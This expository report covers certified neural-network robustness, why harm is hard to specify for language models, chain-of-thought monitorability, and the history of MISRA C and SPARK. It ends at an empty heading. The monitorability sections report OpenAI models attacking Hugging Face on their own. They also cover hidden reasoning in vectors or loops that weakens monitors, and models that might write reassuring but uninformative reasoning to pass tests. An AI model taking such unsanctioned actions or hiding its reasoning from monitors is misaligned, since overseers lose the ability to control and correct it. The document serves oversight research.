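*An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) argues that robustness requires about ten times more data and larger networks than researchers were using. Even more may be needed. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement in which each doubling of the training set added about 5 points of certified accuracy, but generated images have added at most about 8 points in all. They also cite a scaling law for robustness that is tested with attacks rather than proved. The best such network correctly classified 74 percent of attacked CIFAR-10 thumbnails, and reaching the law's plateau of about 90 percent would take some 10³⁰ operations, equal to 10,000 frontier training runs of 10²⁶ operations each. The estimate extrapolates over nine orders of magnitude, so a better method could make it irrelevant.

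Nobody can yet say how many times more compute a certified network needs to match an ordinary one's accuracy, because nobody has shown that any amount would be enough. Certification may raise the constant term in the scaling formula, which is the loss that remains however much compute is used.

Brau and colleagues stress that the guarantee makes an answer stable but not necessarily correct. A network that confidently mistakes a truck for a ship will make the same mistake on every nearby image. The checking software can also be wrong. One program certified 98.42 percent of a set of handwritten digits even though adversarial examples existed within the certified distance. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong or unsupported answer, including the winner, which gave one.

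### The missing specification

Proofs are likely to become easier to produce. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used an AI coding agent to build the competition's runner-up tool in two months. If someone built a tool that could instantly settle any question about any network, an aircraft engineer could use it the same day, but a developer who wanted to prove that a language model is harmless would first have to define X and S.

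The number of possible inputs alone makes proof difficult. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so there are around 10⁹⁴ possible texts of 20 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a tool that can only run the model would have to try them all in the worst case. A proof is therefore practical only if some compact rule describes the inputs.

The imagined tool would remove that difficulty, but it would still need a definition of the forbidden outputs, and nobody knows how to define "harmful" precisely. The same correct answer about a lethal dose can help a nurse or a poisoner, so the text alone doesn't determine whether it should be forbidden. Defining "honest" would require an exact way to compare a model's statements with what the model represents as true, on any subject a user might raise.

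A developer could train a classifier to recognize harmful text and forbid whatever it flags, but the proof would then cover what the classifier flags, including its mistakes, rather than harm itself. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) bounds the probability of a harmful output for one fixed prompt, but methods like this also need somebody to define harm first.

Stability is easy to specify for images, but the same requirement doesn't work well for text. A few altered pixels shouldn't change how a network classifies a stop sign, whereas adding "not" to an instruction should change its response completely. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues that a general limit on sensitivity would also keep attention from focusing sharply on single words, which many tasks require.

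The competition includes one attempt to specify correct behaviour on language, for small networks that should recognize certain kinds of sentence, such as a user asking whether a chatbot is human. The designers generated variants of each sentence, converted each variant into 30 numbers, and took the smallest box containing the results. The network, which has about 4,000 weights, must classify every point in the box correctly. The best tools settled all 1,080 problems, proving 418 and disproving 662. But a point that the network misclassifies may not correspond to any sentence, and a new way of asking the question may fall outside the box. Even a proof for every problem would not show whether the chatbot answers truthfully.

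Ordinary software has a milder form of this problem. Amster, Baker and Henniger (2026) note in *claimcheck* that a proof can't establish whether the specification captures what its author meant. Language models can translate requirements into formal notation, but a proof based on a bad translation creates false confidence. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that the translations usually have correct syntax but much less often have the correct meaning.

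### Properties that engineers can state

Engineers have no complete specification for a safe aircraft either, but they prove the requirements they can state, and the same approach works for some networks. The collision-avoidance networks in the competition come from a prototype of the ACAS Xu system. They take five numbers that describe the distance, angles and speeds of two aircraft, and score five possible instructions to the pilot. One requirement is that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

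Early attempts to check such properties took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem. A counterexample is also useful because it gives the engineers an exact encounter to examine.

Control engineers can prove stronger properties. In another set of problems, a network steers a simulated drone, and a tool has to prove that the drone will settle into a steady state from any starting point in a given region. Two tools reached a definite answer in all 80 cases, proving the property in 68. The simulation uses a second small network to approximate the drone's physics, so the proofs apply to a real drone only as far as that approximation is accurate.

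These successes depend on a handful of inputs and a requirement that can be written as a formula, but a frontier model's customers pay for answers to questions that nobody listed in advance. A more modest use, proposed alongside the language problems, is to have a small verified network screen what reaches a large language model. The proof would then cover the filter, and the language model could remain an ordinary dense network.

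## Written-out reasoning and the pressure to give it up

Frontier models already have one readable part, their chain of thought, and developers spent nothing extra to make it readable. They trained models to write out their reasoning because doing so made the models more capable. The text is readable because the models first learned to write by imitating people.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Written reasoning is often the most informative part of that evidence. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* that Peter Wildeford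 of the think tank AI Policy Network pointed out that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways to work out what had happened.

### Why long calculations pass through text

A standard transformer runs through its layers once for each token it writes. Attention lets a layer use information from earlier positions, but the top layer's results can reach the bottom layer only through the token the model has just written, which becomes part of the input to the next run. If a problem needs more consecutive steps than one run allows, the model has to write out some of the intermediate results.

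Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind quantify this argument in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026). Their measure, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest computation a model can perform without passing through a readable intermediate step. To calculate it, they break a network into operations with at most two inputs, such as one addition, and count the operations in the longest chain where each needs the result of the one before. Operations that can run in parallel count as one step.

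A network with one input, two layers of four neurons and one output has a depth of 9, although it performs far more than nine operations in total. The first layer takes 2 steps, a multiplication and a ReLU. The second takes 4, because it multiplies, adds the four products in pairs over two rounds, and applies a ReLU. The output takes 3, because it multiplies and adds in the same way but has no ReLU.

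Strictly, depth means the depth of the shallowest reasonably sized circuit that computes the same function. Finding that circuit is usually impractical, so the figures for Gemma 3, Google's family of open models, are upper bounds. T is the length of the text in tokens.

| Model | Bound | At the longest text allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
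| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 to 20 steps. The largest model is 2.6 times as deep as the smallest, so ordinary scaling also lets a model do more reasoning without writing it out.

Other designs can change the picture far more:

| Design | What limits opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Number of layers, times a slowly growing term for text length |
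| Recurrent network, which carries a hidden state from token to token | Number of layers plus number of tokens |
| Reasoning in unreadable vectors instead of words | Number of layers times number of reasoning steps |
| Lasting memory that people can't read | Nothing in the design |
| Text diffusion | One run of the network, if its intermediate drafts count as readable |

If Gemma 3 27B reasoned for 1,000 steps in vectors that nobody could read, its bound would rise from under 12,000 to nearly 12 million.

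Mixture-of-experts models probably have shallower hidden reasoning than dense ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' automatic calculator gave 4,096 steps for a mixture-of-experts model with 11 billion active weights, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. They assumed a much shorter text for the mixture-of-experts model, but by the Gemma formula that explains only about 128 steps of the difference. Developers adopted this design to save money, and the shallower hidden reasoning seems to be a side effect.

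Opaque serial depth measures how much hidden reasoning a design allows, but a model may use little of that capacity. Using the measure also requires deciding which steps count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the step alone, and whether training rewarded the step for resembling human writing. They think training that rewards correct answers, which gives the model another incentive, has so far shaped the text less than imitation of human writing has. That could change, in their view, if developers scale up this training a great deal.

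### What a developer gains by skipping the words

A model that reasons in text feeds little information back to its bottom layer at each step. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 151,936 conveys at most about 17 bits. The vector from which the model makes that choice might hold 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each, or 32,768 bits. Much of that capacity may be useless, but only the 17 bits get back to the bottom layer. A model that fed the whole vector back would still have to run all its layers at every step, but it might need fewer steps.

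Zou, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reasoning Agents*, built models that switch between the two modes. They started from Alibaba's open Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights. When the model writes a special marker, it stops producing words. A small added network converts the top layer's vector h into the next input,

next input = h + W₂ σ(W₁h),

where W₁ and W₂ are tables of trained weights and σ is a simple fixed function. For the 4-billion-weight model this adds only about 10 million weights. The model returns to text when the converted vector is closer to the closing marker than to any other token, and it always uses text to call tools such as a search engine.

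Compared with similar models trained to reason only in text, the hybrids produced 35.5 to 54.7 percent fewer tokens, ran 1.8 to 2.6 times as fast and cost 2.7 to 3.7 times less to run. Accuracy improved by an average of 10.4 percent, but unevenly. For the 14-billion-weight model, the score on a set of math problems rose only from 87.4 to 88.2, while the score on WebWalker, a test of finding information on websites, rose from 40.5 to 49.5. During reinforcement learning, this model moved more of its reasoning out of text, even though Zou and colleagues did not reward the models for using vectors.

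The vectors may still be readable. Zou and colleagues translate each one into the token whose vector is closest. Replacing every reasoning vector with its translation lowered math accuracy by one point, to 87.2, while using random tokens lowered it to 44.6. On these problems, the translation captures nearly everything the model uses. That is encouraging, but they had trained the added network to produce vectors close to those of real words, a requirement that a developer who cared only about performance could drop. The result also suggests that some of the saving comes from using fewer words, which a model might learn to do in plain text.

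Nobody has published such gains for a frontier model, and existing software for serving models would need changes to run the hybrids. Still, a threefold cut in running costs is a strong reason for a company to try them.

### The Astra case

On September 1, 2026, the technology publication *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built its next model, Astra, with recurrent depth. Models of this kind, also called looped transformers, run some of their layers several times before writing a token. Using 32 layers twice gives the depth of 64 layers with the weights of 32. The commercial appeal, as Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, is more performance from a smaller and cheaper model. ("Neuralese" is the researchers' word for reasoning in a form that people can't read.)

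The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, said the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Several experts told Kahn they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because competitors might copy the technique and take it further.

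Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, answered that the depth of computation in the company's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a 2023 model, but did not deny the use of recurrence. A looped transformer is also a milder change than reasoning in vectors, because it passes no more hidden information from one token to the next than an ordinary transformer does. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, noted that adding loops has the same effect as moving from a small GPT model to a bigger one.

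Greenblatt replied that OpenAI could still increase the depth later, even if it is low today. No setting can deepen a finished ordinary model, but some looped models work with more loops than they usually had in training. The forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* discusses how far the number of loops might rise, using figures from a literature summary that an AI model wrote. Huginn, a research model with 3.5 billion weights, trained with an average of 32 loops and can use 64. Of two later research models, Ouro used four loops and Loopie, the largest looped model in the literature at 20 billion weights, used two. If a few loops remain the most efficient choice at frontier scale, cost will discourage developers from adding many more.

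A factor of two may matter more than it seems. The post cites an estimate that a model needs only 1.3 times as many layers to double the length of the tasks it can do without writing anything down. By that estimate, twice the layers would make those tasks about six times as long. The post expresses little confidence in the exact figure and predicts that loops will help less than separate layers do.

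OpenAI released Astra on September 3. Its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less monitorable than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and calls preserving monitorability a core goal. The more detailed *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the decrease as substantial. Most of the decrease came from Astra's shorter reasoning, which was sometimes almost empty and often left out what a monitor needed. When Astra did write at length, most of the difference disappeared, though not on every test.

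OpenAI also measured how well its models obey arbitrary instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. Readers can trust this text less when a model has more control over it. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol complied 16.1 percent of the time and Astra 60.9 percent. OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes in architecture don't explain this increase, but that statement doesn't cover Astra's greater ability to reason without writing it out.

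### Losing readable reasoning without changing the design

Three days after the release, Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was "progressively diminishing". The essay gives three causes, none of which is a new architecture. Two are that models have become better at reasoning about their own reasoning and changing it, and that better pretraining makes them much more capable without written reasoning.

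The remaining cause is that a model's reasoning has become hard to separate from its other output. OpenAI tries to reward models for their results and leave their reasoning alone, because a model punished for unwelcome thoughts might just learn not to write them down. But models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems, much of which developers have to supervise.

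AISI's tests in December 2026 fit this account. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra could, without writing out its reasoning, solve math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. A separate analysis, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, estimates that Astra succeeds half the time on tasks of probably 15 to 40 minutes, but says that existing tests are too short to measure this reliably.

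It's unclear from Astra how much of this comes from pretraining, because OpenAI reportedly changed its architecture as well. But if Pachocki is right that better pretraining contributes, a ban on new architectures would slow the loss of readable reasoning, not stop it.

Ordinary cost-cutting also adds pressure to shorten written-out reasoning. Customers and developers both prefer an answer that takes fewer tokens. A company that shortens its model's reasoning to save money leaves less for a monitor to read, even if nobody there decided to give up monitoring.

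### The monitorability tax

The monitorability tax is the extra cost of matching a model's capability while keeping its reasoning readable. A developer could take on this cost by forgoing vectors and extra loops, by having the model write more than it needs to, or by using a shallower model that has to write more to solve the same problem. In OpenAI's tests, longer reasoning generally made models easier to monitor.

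The hybrid models give a rough idea of the amount. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year serving a model that reasons in text, and a rival does the same work for 2.7 to 3.7 times less. Staying with text then costs the company an extra $6.3 billion to $7.3 billion a year. Falling prices would close that gap in five or six months at the 13-fold yearly decline that Epoch AI estimates, or in 10 to 14 months at the slower rate of 3.2-fold. This assumes that results from models with at most 14 billion weights carry over to the frontier, which may well be wrong.

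Even so, this overhead is modest compared with that of ParityTransformers, which need 8 to 14 times as much training. Developers of reasoning models would also be turning down a saving to keep a benefit they already use, rather than taking on extra training for one they don't yet have. OpenAI has accepted some restrictions to keep that benefit. It hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users, mainly to avoid pressure to train the text to look good. Pachocki adds that hiding it also helped OpenAI commercially by keeping competitors from copying the model.

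### Disclosure, agreements and regulation

Disclosure would take the least work of the proposed remedies. Greenblatt asked OpenAI whether it could easily deploy Astra at a much greater depth, whether Astra's hidden reasoning was a jump above the trend, and whether the new design made large increases in depth attractive in future models. Part of the answer would be easy to produce, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues' calculator needs only a model's design, not its trained weights, and runs in a few seconds. It overestimates the depth of the Gemma models by about 28 percent compared with a calculation by hand. A developer could publish the calculator's depth estimate while keeping the design secret.

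Some researchers want a voluntary norm that no company should give up any monitorability for performance. OpenAI's commitment is looser. In the system card, OpenAI promises not to accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that its models are aligned, but it doesn't define the limit. A company under competitive pressure could easily decide that it hasn't reached an undefined limit.

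Pachocki doesn't think voluntary commitments are enough in the long run. He calls for widely mandated safety standards that auditors, government agencies or international bodies would enforce, and hopes that companies will slow down voluntarily until such standards exist. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue from a legal point of view that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability, and that making AI more capable must not make it harder for people to scrutinize.

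### Rules about designs and rules about results

A regulator, or companies that wanted an agreement, could limit either a model's architecture or the measured behavior of the finished model. A limit on architecture is easier to check because an auditor can calculate opaque serial depth before training starts, and the model can't influence the result.

It is difficult to choose the limit. The researcher Fabien Roger, in a definition meant for forecasting, counts an AI as reasoning mainly in text if it never performs more than 100,000 serial operations without passing through words. By Roger's count, which is coarser than DeepMind's, one run of GPT-3 takes about 400. A model of that depth could loop 250 times and still qualify, so the definition would include every looped model mentioned above. Geoffrey Irving has been asking specialists in circuit complexity about such bounds, and reports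 that they think a limit on depth achieves much only if it is very low. A limit that low would probably rule out ordinary large transformers too.

Astra is the clearest evidence against relying on depth alone. According to Pachocki, it is at most twice as deep as GPT-4, yet in AISI's tests, without writing out its reasoning, it could solve problems nearly seven times as long as any earlier model could. A rule specifically against loops would be even worse, because it would forbid using 32 layers twice but allow using 64 layers once, although both are equally deep.

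Rules about results would cover every cause, including better pretraining. A standard might limit the length of the problems a model can solve without writing, or require that a monitor catch a given share of planted misbehavior. But developers can run these tests only on a trained model, when they have already paid for the training and have a strong incentive to release the model. The tests also go out of date, as the Astra estimate shows. Scores depend on the monitor and on how much the model writes, and they can improve for the wrong reasons. OpenAI found that some of Astra's apparent gains came from the monitor's mistakes about the older model. If developers trained models to pass the tests, the models might learn to write reasoning that looks reassuring but isn't informative.

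On balance, results are a better basis than depth for deciding whether a developer may release a model, because they measure what the monitor needs. Depth is more useful as an early warning that developers disclose before training. A rule about the design makes more sense when the design sets no useful limit on hidden reasoning, as with a lasting memory that nobody can read. No test of a few hours could show what such a model might work out over months of use.

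## How restricted programming languages survived in critical software

For decades, engineers who write software for aircraft, cars and trains have used language subsets that forbid hard-to-analyze features. The history of the two best-known subsets, MISRA C and SPARK, supports only part of the common explanation that subsets survive because regulators or the threat of lawsuits force companies to use them. If that explanation were right, AI developers would be unlikely to adopt analyzable architectures without similar pressure.

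### MISRA C

C is the most widely used language for software inside devices such as engine controllers. It is fast and runs on almost any chip, partly because the C standard leaves the results of some operations undefined. *The MISRA C Coding Standard and its Role in the Development* (Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill, 2018) gives the example of shifting the number 1 left by 32 binary places in a 32-bit variable. The 1 should drop off the end and leave 0, but Intel's 32-bit processors read only the last five binary digits of the shift count. For 32 those digits are all zeros, so the processor doesn't shift at all and the result is 1. Because the C standard allows any result, a tool can't work out from the source code what the program will do.

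MISRA C bans or limits such operations, along with features that programmers often misuse. It forbids recursion, for example, and restricts conversions between numbers and pointers. The 2025 edition has 223 rules, and AbsInt's *Astrée and RuleChecker release 25.04* (2025) describes a commercial checker that supports 222 of them. A few rules are absolute, but most allow written exceptions, called deviations. For instance, an engineer may need to convert a fixed number into a pointer to access hardware, and can do so after recording why this is necessary and safe.

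A tool can check the ban on recursion by looking for cycles in the graph of function calls. It raises no false alarms if the program also avoids function pointers.

Some rules are harder to check. In the edition that Bagnara and colleagues studied, 40 of 173 guidelines depended on what the program does when it runs, so a tool sometimes can't determine whether the code complies. For the rule against reading a variable before setting it, they prefer a simple, strict check to a sophisticated one. A sophisticated tool can follow a variable through nested loops and correctly conclude that the code is safe, but a reviewer can't easily confirm that conclusion. They think that if confirming it takes more than a minute per variable, the program obeys the rule but defeats its purpose.

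### SPARK

SPARK is a subset of Ada, a language the US Defense Department commissioned. Bernard Carré and Trevor Jennings defined it informally in 1987, according to *The development and deployment of formal methods in the UK* (2020). The 2014 redesign covered much more of Ada. But it still excluded pointers, run-time memory allocation, exception handling and aliasing (using two names for the same piece of memory), according to *Development and Verification of a Flight Stack for a High-Altitude Glider* (2017).

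Suppose a program sets x to 1 and then y to 2. If x and y might share memory, x could now be 2, and an analysis tool has to consider that possibility for every pair of names. Without such aliasing, x is still 1. Programmers had to use awkward workarounds to get this certainty, and *Safe Pointers in SPARK 2014* (Jaloyan, 2017) called the absence of pointers the language's main limitation. Later versions of SPARK allow pointers under ownership rules similar to those of Rust, a newer language.

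SPARK's prover, GNATprove, turns each risky operation into a mathematical statement called a proof obligation. For example, if a program adds up 100 readings of at most 1,000 each, the total can't exceed 100,000. A 32-bit integer can hold values up to about 2.1 billion, so the addition can't overflow. Automatic solvers prove such statements for all inputs. Developers can also specify what a function should compute and try to prove that it does.

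A company using SPARK doesn't have to prove everything about its code, so it can decide how much assurance to pay for. *Verifying User Interfaces using SPARK Ada* (2025), a case study of a syringe pump, describes levels of assurance that run from Stone to Platinum. At Stone, the code only has to stay within the SPARK subset of Ada. At Gold, the prover confirms chosen properties, usually for only part of the program, and Platinum is a complete proof.

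### What the subsets cost

Electronic Design's *The Human Side of MISRA C Compliance* puts the extra effort for MISRA C at 10 to 15 percent if a team adopts it early, and at 30 to 35 percent if it has to rework old code. Early adoption therefore multiplies labor by 1.1 to 1.15, while the ParityTransformers of Mack and colleagues multiply computation by 8 to 14. Although labor and computation are different measures, the gap is large enough to matter to anyone who cites MISRA C as a precedent for AI.

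Proof in SPARK takes much more work. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) reports that a junior developer needed about six weeks, or about 240 working hours, to implement FrodoKEM, an encryption method designed to resist quantum computers, and prove the code free of run-time errors. AI coding agents did a comparable job with about six hours of human supervision. In this single comparison, the agents reduced human time by a factor of about 40, or about 20 if the time spent on review and on preparing their instructions is included.

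The agents later wrote most of a collection of 77,700 lines of code, for which GNATprove settled 49,280 proof obligations. If other teams get similar results, the cost of using restricted languages will fall sharply, and companies that aren't required to use them will have more reason to.

### From a safety standard to a tool's report

Although laws rarely require companies to use MISRA C or SPARK, developers of critical systems follow functional safety standards for developing equipment whose failure could hurt people. DO-178C, for aircraft software, sets objectives and lists the evidence a developer has to produce, requiring more where a failure would do more harm. Aviation authorities accept it as one way to show that software is fit to fly. IEC 61508, for industrial systems, grades techniques by how strongly it recommends them at each level of risk. ISO 26262 for cars and EN 50128 for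 railways work in much the same way.

Bagnara and colleagues write that all four standards mandate or recommend language subsets. EE World's *How does MISRA fit into automotive and industrial systems* notes that ISO 26262 cites MISRA C as a suitable subset of C. A company may use another method if it can persuade an assessor that the method is as good, but buying a MISRA checker is usually cheaper. SPARK has the same appeal, since Jaloyan lists all these standards except ISO 26262 among those SPARK's tools can help meet.

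One requirement shows how this works in practice. IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 encourage programmers to give each function a single exit, so that a reviewer can see where it ends. MISRA C's 2004 edition turned this into rule 14.7, which the following function breaks:

```c
int limit(int speed) {
    if (speed > 100) {
        return 100;
    }
    return speed;          /* second exit */
}
```

A checker reports the file, the line and the number of the rule. The programmer can then store the answer in a variable and return it once at the end:

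```c
int limit(int speed) {
    int result = speed;
    if (speed > 100) {
        result = 100;
    }
    return result;
}
```

If the programmer prefers the first version, the team writes a deviation record. MISRA's compliance guide (2020) also calls for a summary covering each guideline. The assessor can read this summary and the deviation records instead of the whole program.

In 2025, MISRA stopped requiring each function to have a single exit point. But the software company Qt warns that IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 still encourage comparable practices, so some projects may keep enforcing the old rule. Once a rule is part of the evidence for approval, companies can have reason to keep it even after the organization that wrote it has dropped it.

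### The Ada mandate

In the 1970s the US Defense Department was paying for software in hundreds of languages and dialects, many of which served only a few systems. It held a competition for a common language, and a team led by the French computer scientist Jean Ichbiah won in 1979 with the design that became Ada. Ada compilers caught many mistakes that C compilers let through, but the department had also wanted a common language so that it could stop paying to maintain so many.

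From 1984, the U.S. Department of Defense required Ada for new mission-critical systems. In 1990 Congress extended the requirement to all of the department's software where Ada was cost-effective. Programs could apply for waivers, and enforcement was uneven. Early Ada compilers were expensive and often slow, while the much larger commercial market invested in tools for C and later C++. The mandate still reduced the number of languages the department used, from more than 450 in 1983 to 37 by 1996. That year, a National Research Council committee recommended limiting the mandate to warfighting software. In April 1997 the department dropped it and told programs to choose languages as part of their normal engineering decisions.

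Many new US military projects then moved to C and C++. Most of the F-22 fighter's software is in Ada, which had been mandated, but the newer F-35 relies heavily on C++. Lockheed Martin still wrote a coding standard for the F-35 that restricted which parts of C++ its programmers could use. Bagnara and colleagues report that the first edition of MISRA C influenced this standard.

Ada is still used in aircraft, air traffic control and railways. Boeing used it for most of the software in the 777, although the mandate never applied to that airliner. Siemens' *Writing safer, clearer C* (2016) groups Ada with languages that have been widely used but never universally accepted. The mandate could make contractors write Ada, but it could not create a large supply of programmers and cheap tools outside defense. As RMB Consulting points out, MISRA tried to make C safer instead of requiring a safer language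 such as Ada. This was easier because carmakers could keep their programmers and compilers.

### The Toyota case

In September 2007, Jean Bookout lost control of the throttle of a 2005 Toyota Camry while leaving an Oklahoma highway. The car left a 150-foot skid mark and hit an embankment. Bookout was badly hurt, and the passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. Other Toyota drivers had reported sudden acceleration, and the US government asked NASA to help investigate. NASA's team leader said in NASA Tech Briefs' *CodeSonar, Coverity Prevent, and Uno software* (2011) that the team had found no evidence that an electronic malfunction caused large unintended accelerations.

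Bookout and Schwarz's family sued, and their software experts reached a different conclusion. Michael Barr's team spent about 18 months with Toyota's source code. In his trial slides, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, Barr reported more than 80,000 violations of MISRA C. Toyota had said publicly between 2002 and 2004 that it followed MISRA C, but its coding standard contained only 11 of the rules, and its code broke five of those.

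One of the violations was recursion. The Camry's engine computer had 4,096 bytes for its stack, the memory that holds the data of functions still running. Toyota had told NASA that the program used at most 41 percent of it. Barr calculated 94 percent, not counting recursion. Toyota's analysis had missed calls through pointers, about 350 library and assembly functions, and the memory that the operating system needs to switch between tasks. If the stack overflowed, it could overwrite data that the operating system used to keep its tasks running. Barr thought the most likely cause of the crash was that one task, which controlled the throttle and many of the safety checks, had stopped running.

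The experts could not prove this. Barr admitted in his slides that nobody could identify the specific defect with complete certainty, partly because restarting the car erased the evidence. He also argued, in remarks published in Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013), that NASA had failed to find a software cause but never ruled one out.

In October 2013 the jury found for Bookout on product liability. The District Court of Oklahoma County's *Verdict Form* shows that the jury also found reckless disregard of Bookout's rights but no malice, and rejected the claim of deceit. The jury awarded $3 million in total, and Toyota settled before jurors could decide on punitive damages.

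On the form, jurors did not have to say which defect caused the crash or whether Toyota should have followed MISRA C. The verdict therefore did not establish that breaking a coding rule caused the crash, and it did not make the rules a legal duty. The skid marks may have mattered as much as the software. Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a firm critical of Toyota, quotes one of the plaintiffs' lawyers as saying that Toyota "just couldn't explain those away". Toyota had won a similar case in California earlier the same month.

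Coding rules can still matter in court. Midpage's *In re Toyota Motor Corp* summarizes a ruling in another Toyota case that admitted some expert testimony on coding practices because the testimony was relevant to whether the design's risks outweighed its usefulness. If a company ignores a well-known industry standard, the other side's experts can count the violations. But the Bookout verdict came 15 years after the first edition of MISRA C, so it can't explain how the rules became established.

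### Companies that chose subsets

MISRA C began as advice. The MISRA project started in 1990 as part of a UK government program called SafeIT and later became self-supporting. Its 1994 guidelines for vehicle software recommended a restricted language. Ford and Land Rover were each writing their own rules for C at the time, and the companies in the MISRA consortium decided to share the work. They published the first edition of MISRA C in 1998, years before ISO 26262 existed.

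Customers supplied some of the pressure. InformIT's *Coding Guidelines* attributes the interest in such rules to buyers who had lost money on faulty software and wanted assurances from their suppliers. To a supplier with one large customer, a contract may feel much like a regulation, but these buyers' motive was financial.

Some users were far from any safety regulator. In the late 2000s, the chipmaker NXP, whose products included software for televisions, was introducing MISRA C for new projects. Nvidia began using SPARK for security-critical firmware in 2018, mainly to keep attackers out. The US National Security Agency, acting as a customer rather than a regulator, commissioned Tokeneer, a security system written in SPARK, to test the method. It later let the developers publish the whole project, including the proofs, so that others could look for defects.

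These examples show that subsets can survive without compulsion, but not that they would be as common without it. SPARK remains a specialist's language after nearly 40 years, and most of its users work in fields where someone demands strong evidence. Voluntary adoption can also be shallow, as Toyota's 11 rules show. In the survey behind Perforce's *2026 State of Automotive Software Development Report* (2026), 82 percent of respondents used at least one coding standard and the rest used none. Perforce sells tools for checking such standards, so its respondents may be more interested in them than the rest of the industry.

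### Whether the rules reduce faults

Studies of real code don't support a fixed ratio of bugs to MISRA C violations. Safety Research & Strategies cites one such ratio, a rule of thumb that every 30 violations lead to three minor bugs and one major one. By that rule, the 81,514 violations that Barr counted would mean about 2,700 major bugs in a single engine computer.

Hatton (2005), in *Language subsetting in an industrial context*, ran checkers on seven commercial programs with about 135,000 lines of C. For every warning about a genuine fault, the 2004 edition produced about 35 that had no known connection with failure. Every correction also carries some risk p of introducing a new fault. If a program has f genuine faults and g false alarms, and programmers correct them all, about p(f + g) faults remain. The program gets worse if

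p(f + g) > f.

With 35 false alarms for each genuine fault, correcting every warning adds more faults than it removes if the chance that a correction introduces a fault exceeds 1/36, or about 3 percent. Hatton used a rate of 15 percent, from a 1984 study at IBM. A typical 1,000 lines of C contain about 8 detectable faults, so at that rate programmers would make 288 corrections and end up with about 43 faults.

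That number is hard to believe. Many of the false alarms are about trivial things, such as missing braces, and adding braces is surely less risky than repairing a fault in a large IBM system. The argument also applies only to old code that programmers have to change. It's a good reason not to impose all the rules on a finished program, but it doesn't show that a team would do worse by following them from the start.

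In *Assessing the Value of Coding Standards* (2008), Boogerd and Moonen tested the rules on NXP's records for driver software used to watch television on a phone. They tracked every violation through the project's history to see whether programmers later changed that line to fix a fault. About 17 percent of all lines were part of some fix, so picking lines at random would have been right about 17 percent of the time. Only 9 of the 72 rules that the code broke did significantly better, and violations of 29 rules never coincided with a fix. The single-exit rule produced 402 violations, 2 percent of them on lines that programmers later fixed.

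Boogerd and Moonen repeated the analysis on a larger television component in *Evaluating the Relation Between Coding Standard Violations and Faults* (2009). Ten of 88 rules predicted faults, but only one of those had done so in the first study. Some of the ten may have passed by luck, since about four of 88 useless rules could pass such a test by chance. Three of the ten concerned conversions between types of number, which an architect on the project independently suspected of causing faults. They recommend choosing rules for each kind of software instead of enforcing them all.

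Neither project had used a coding standard, so the studies can't show how many faults the rules would have prevented. They also don't measure how much the rules help analysis. A ban on recursion, for example, lets a tool calculate the maximum size of the stack, which is useful even if no recursive function has ever failed. Bagnara and colleagues stress that a violation isn't necessarily an error and that the rules are meant to prevent mistakes and help reviewers. They work for a company that sells MISRA checkers, and their defense makes the benefit harder to measure, but it fits rules meant to make programs analyzable. The evidence that MISRA C as a whole reduces faults is weak, but some of its rules clearly make programs easier to analyze.

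SPARK's benefit is easier to establish, because a completed proof rules out a whole class of error, though not a wrong specification. One of Philipp's AI agents wrote code for a secure connection that combined two pieces of data in the wrong order when making encryption keys. Every proof obligation passed, because none described the correct order. The mistake showed up only when the program tried to exchange encrypted data with another program, OpenSSH.

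### What made the obligations workable

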